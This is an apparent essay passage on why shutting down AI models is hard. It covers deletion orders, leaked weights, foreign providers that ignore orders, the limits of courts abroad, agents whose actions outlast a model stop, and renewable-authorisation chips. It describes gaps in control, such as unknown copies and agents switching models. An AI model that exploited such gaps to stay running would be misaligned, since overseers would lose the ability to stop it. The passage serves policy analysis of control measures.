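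Ordering someone to delete a model does not solve the problem either. In 2021, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo company, to delete face-recognition models trained on users' pictures without proper consent. Perez notes that the commission had to rely on the company's sworn statement that it had complied, because outsiders cannot easily verify that no copy remains. The commission at least knew which company to order, whereas a popular open model may have thousands of unknown holders in dozens of countries.

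Someone could also steal or leak a model's weights before the developer releases it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) suggests that regulators may need to license development as well as deployment, partly because of this risk. Strong security during training therefore helps make a later stop order effective.

A foreign company that runs a model on its own servers could switch the model off but may refuse, as DeepSeek did when it left its website open to Italians. Officials can then turn to businesses in their jurisdiction, such as app stores, internet providers and cloud companies. Perez would let an agency give orders to providers of computing power, services that host models and the gateways that connect agents to their tools. This could stop a foreign developer's model on an American cloud, but not the same model in a data centre abroad.

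Courts disagree about whether their orders should apply worldwide. In *Google v. Equustek* (2017), Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order for Google to remove certain search results worldwide. In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the EU's highest court declined to require worldwide removal under EU privacy law. Even a worldwide order works only if the company has something to lose in the country where it was issued. Google has offices and customers almost everywhere, but a developer with no assets in Canada could ignore a Canadian court's order.

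Agents complicate a shutdown further because the program directing an agent may run on one company's server and the model on another's. If the developer stops the model, instructions the agent has already sent may still take effect, and the program may switch to a different model. A shutdown also does not cancel payments the agent has made or restore records it has deleted. Perez therefore suggests a delay before some actions become final, such as a hold on a transfer before settlement, so that someone can cancel them.

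Some researchers have proposed computer chips that keep working only if a manufacturer or regulator regularly renews their authorisation. Withholding renewal could stop a downloaded model without anyone having to find the copy first. The scheme would not affect chips that people already own, and whoever controlled the renewals could cut off harmless users along with dangerous ones.
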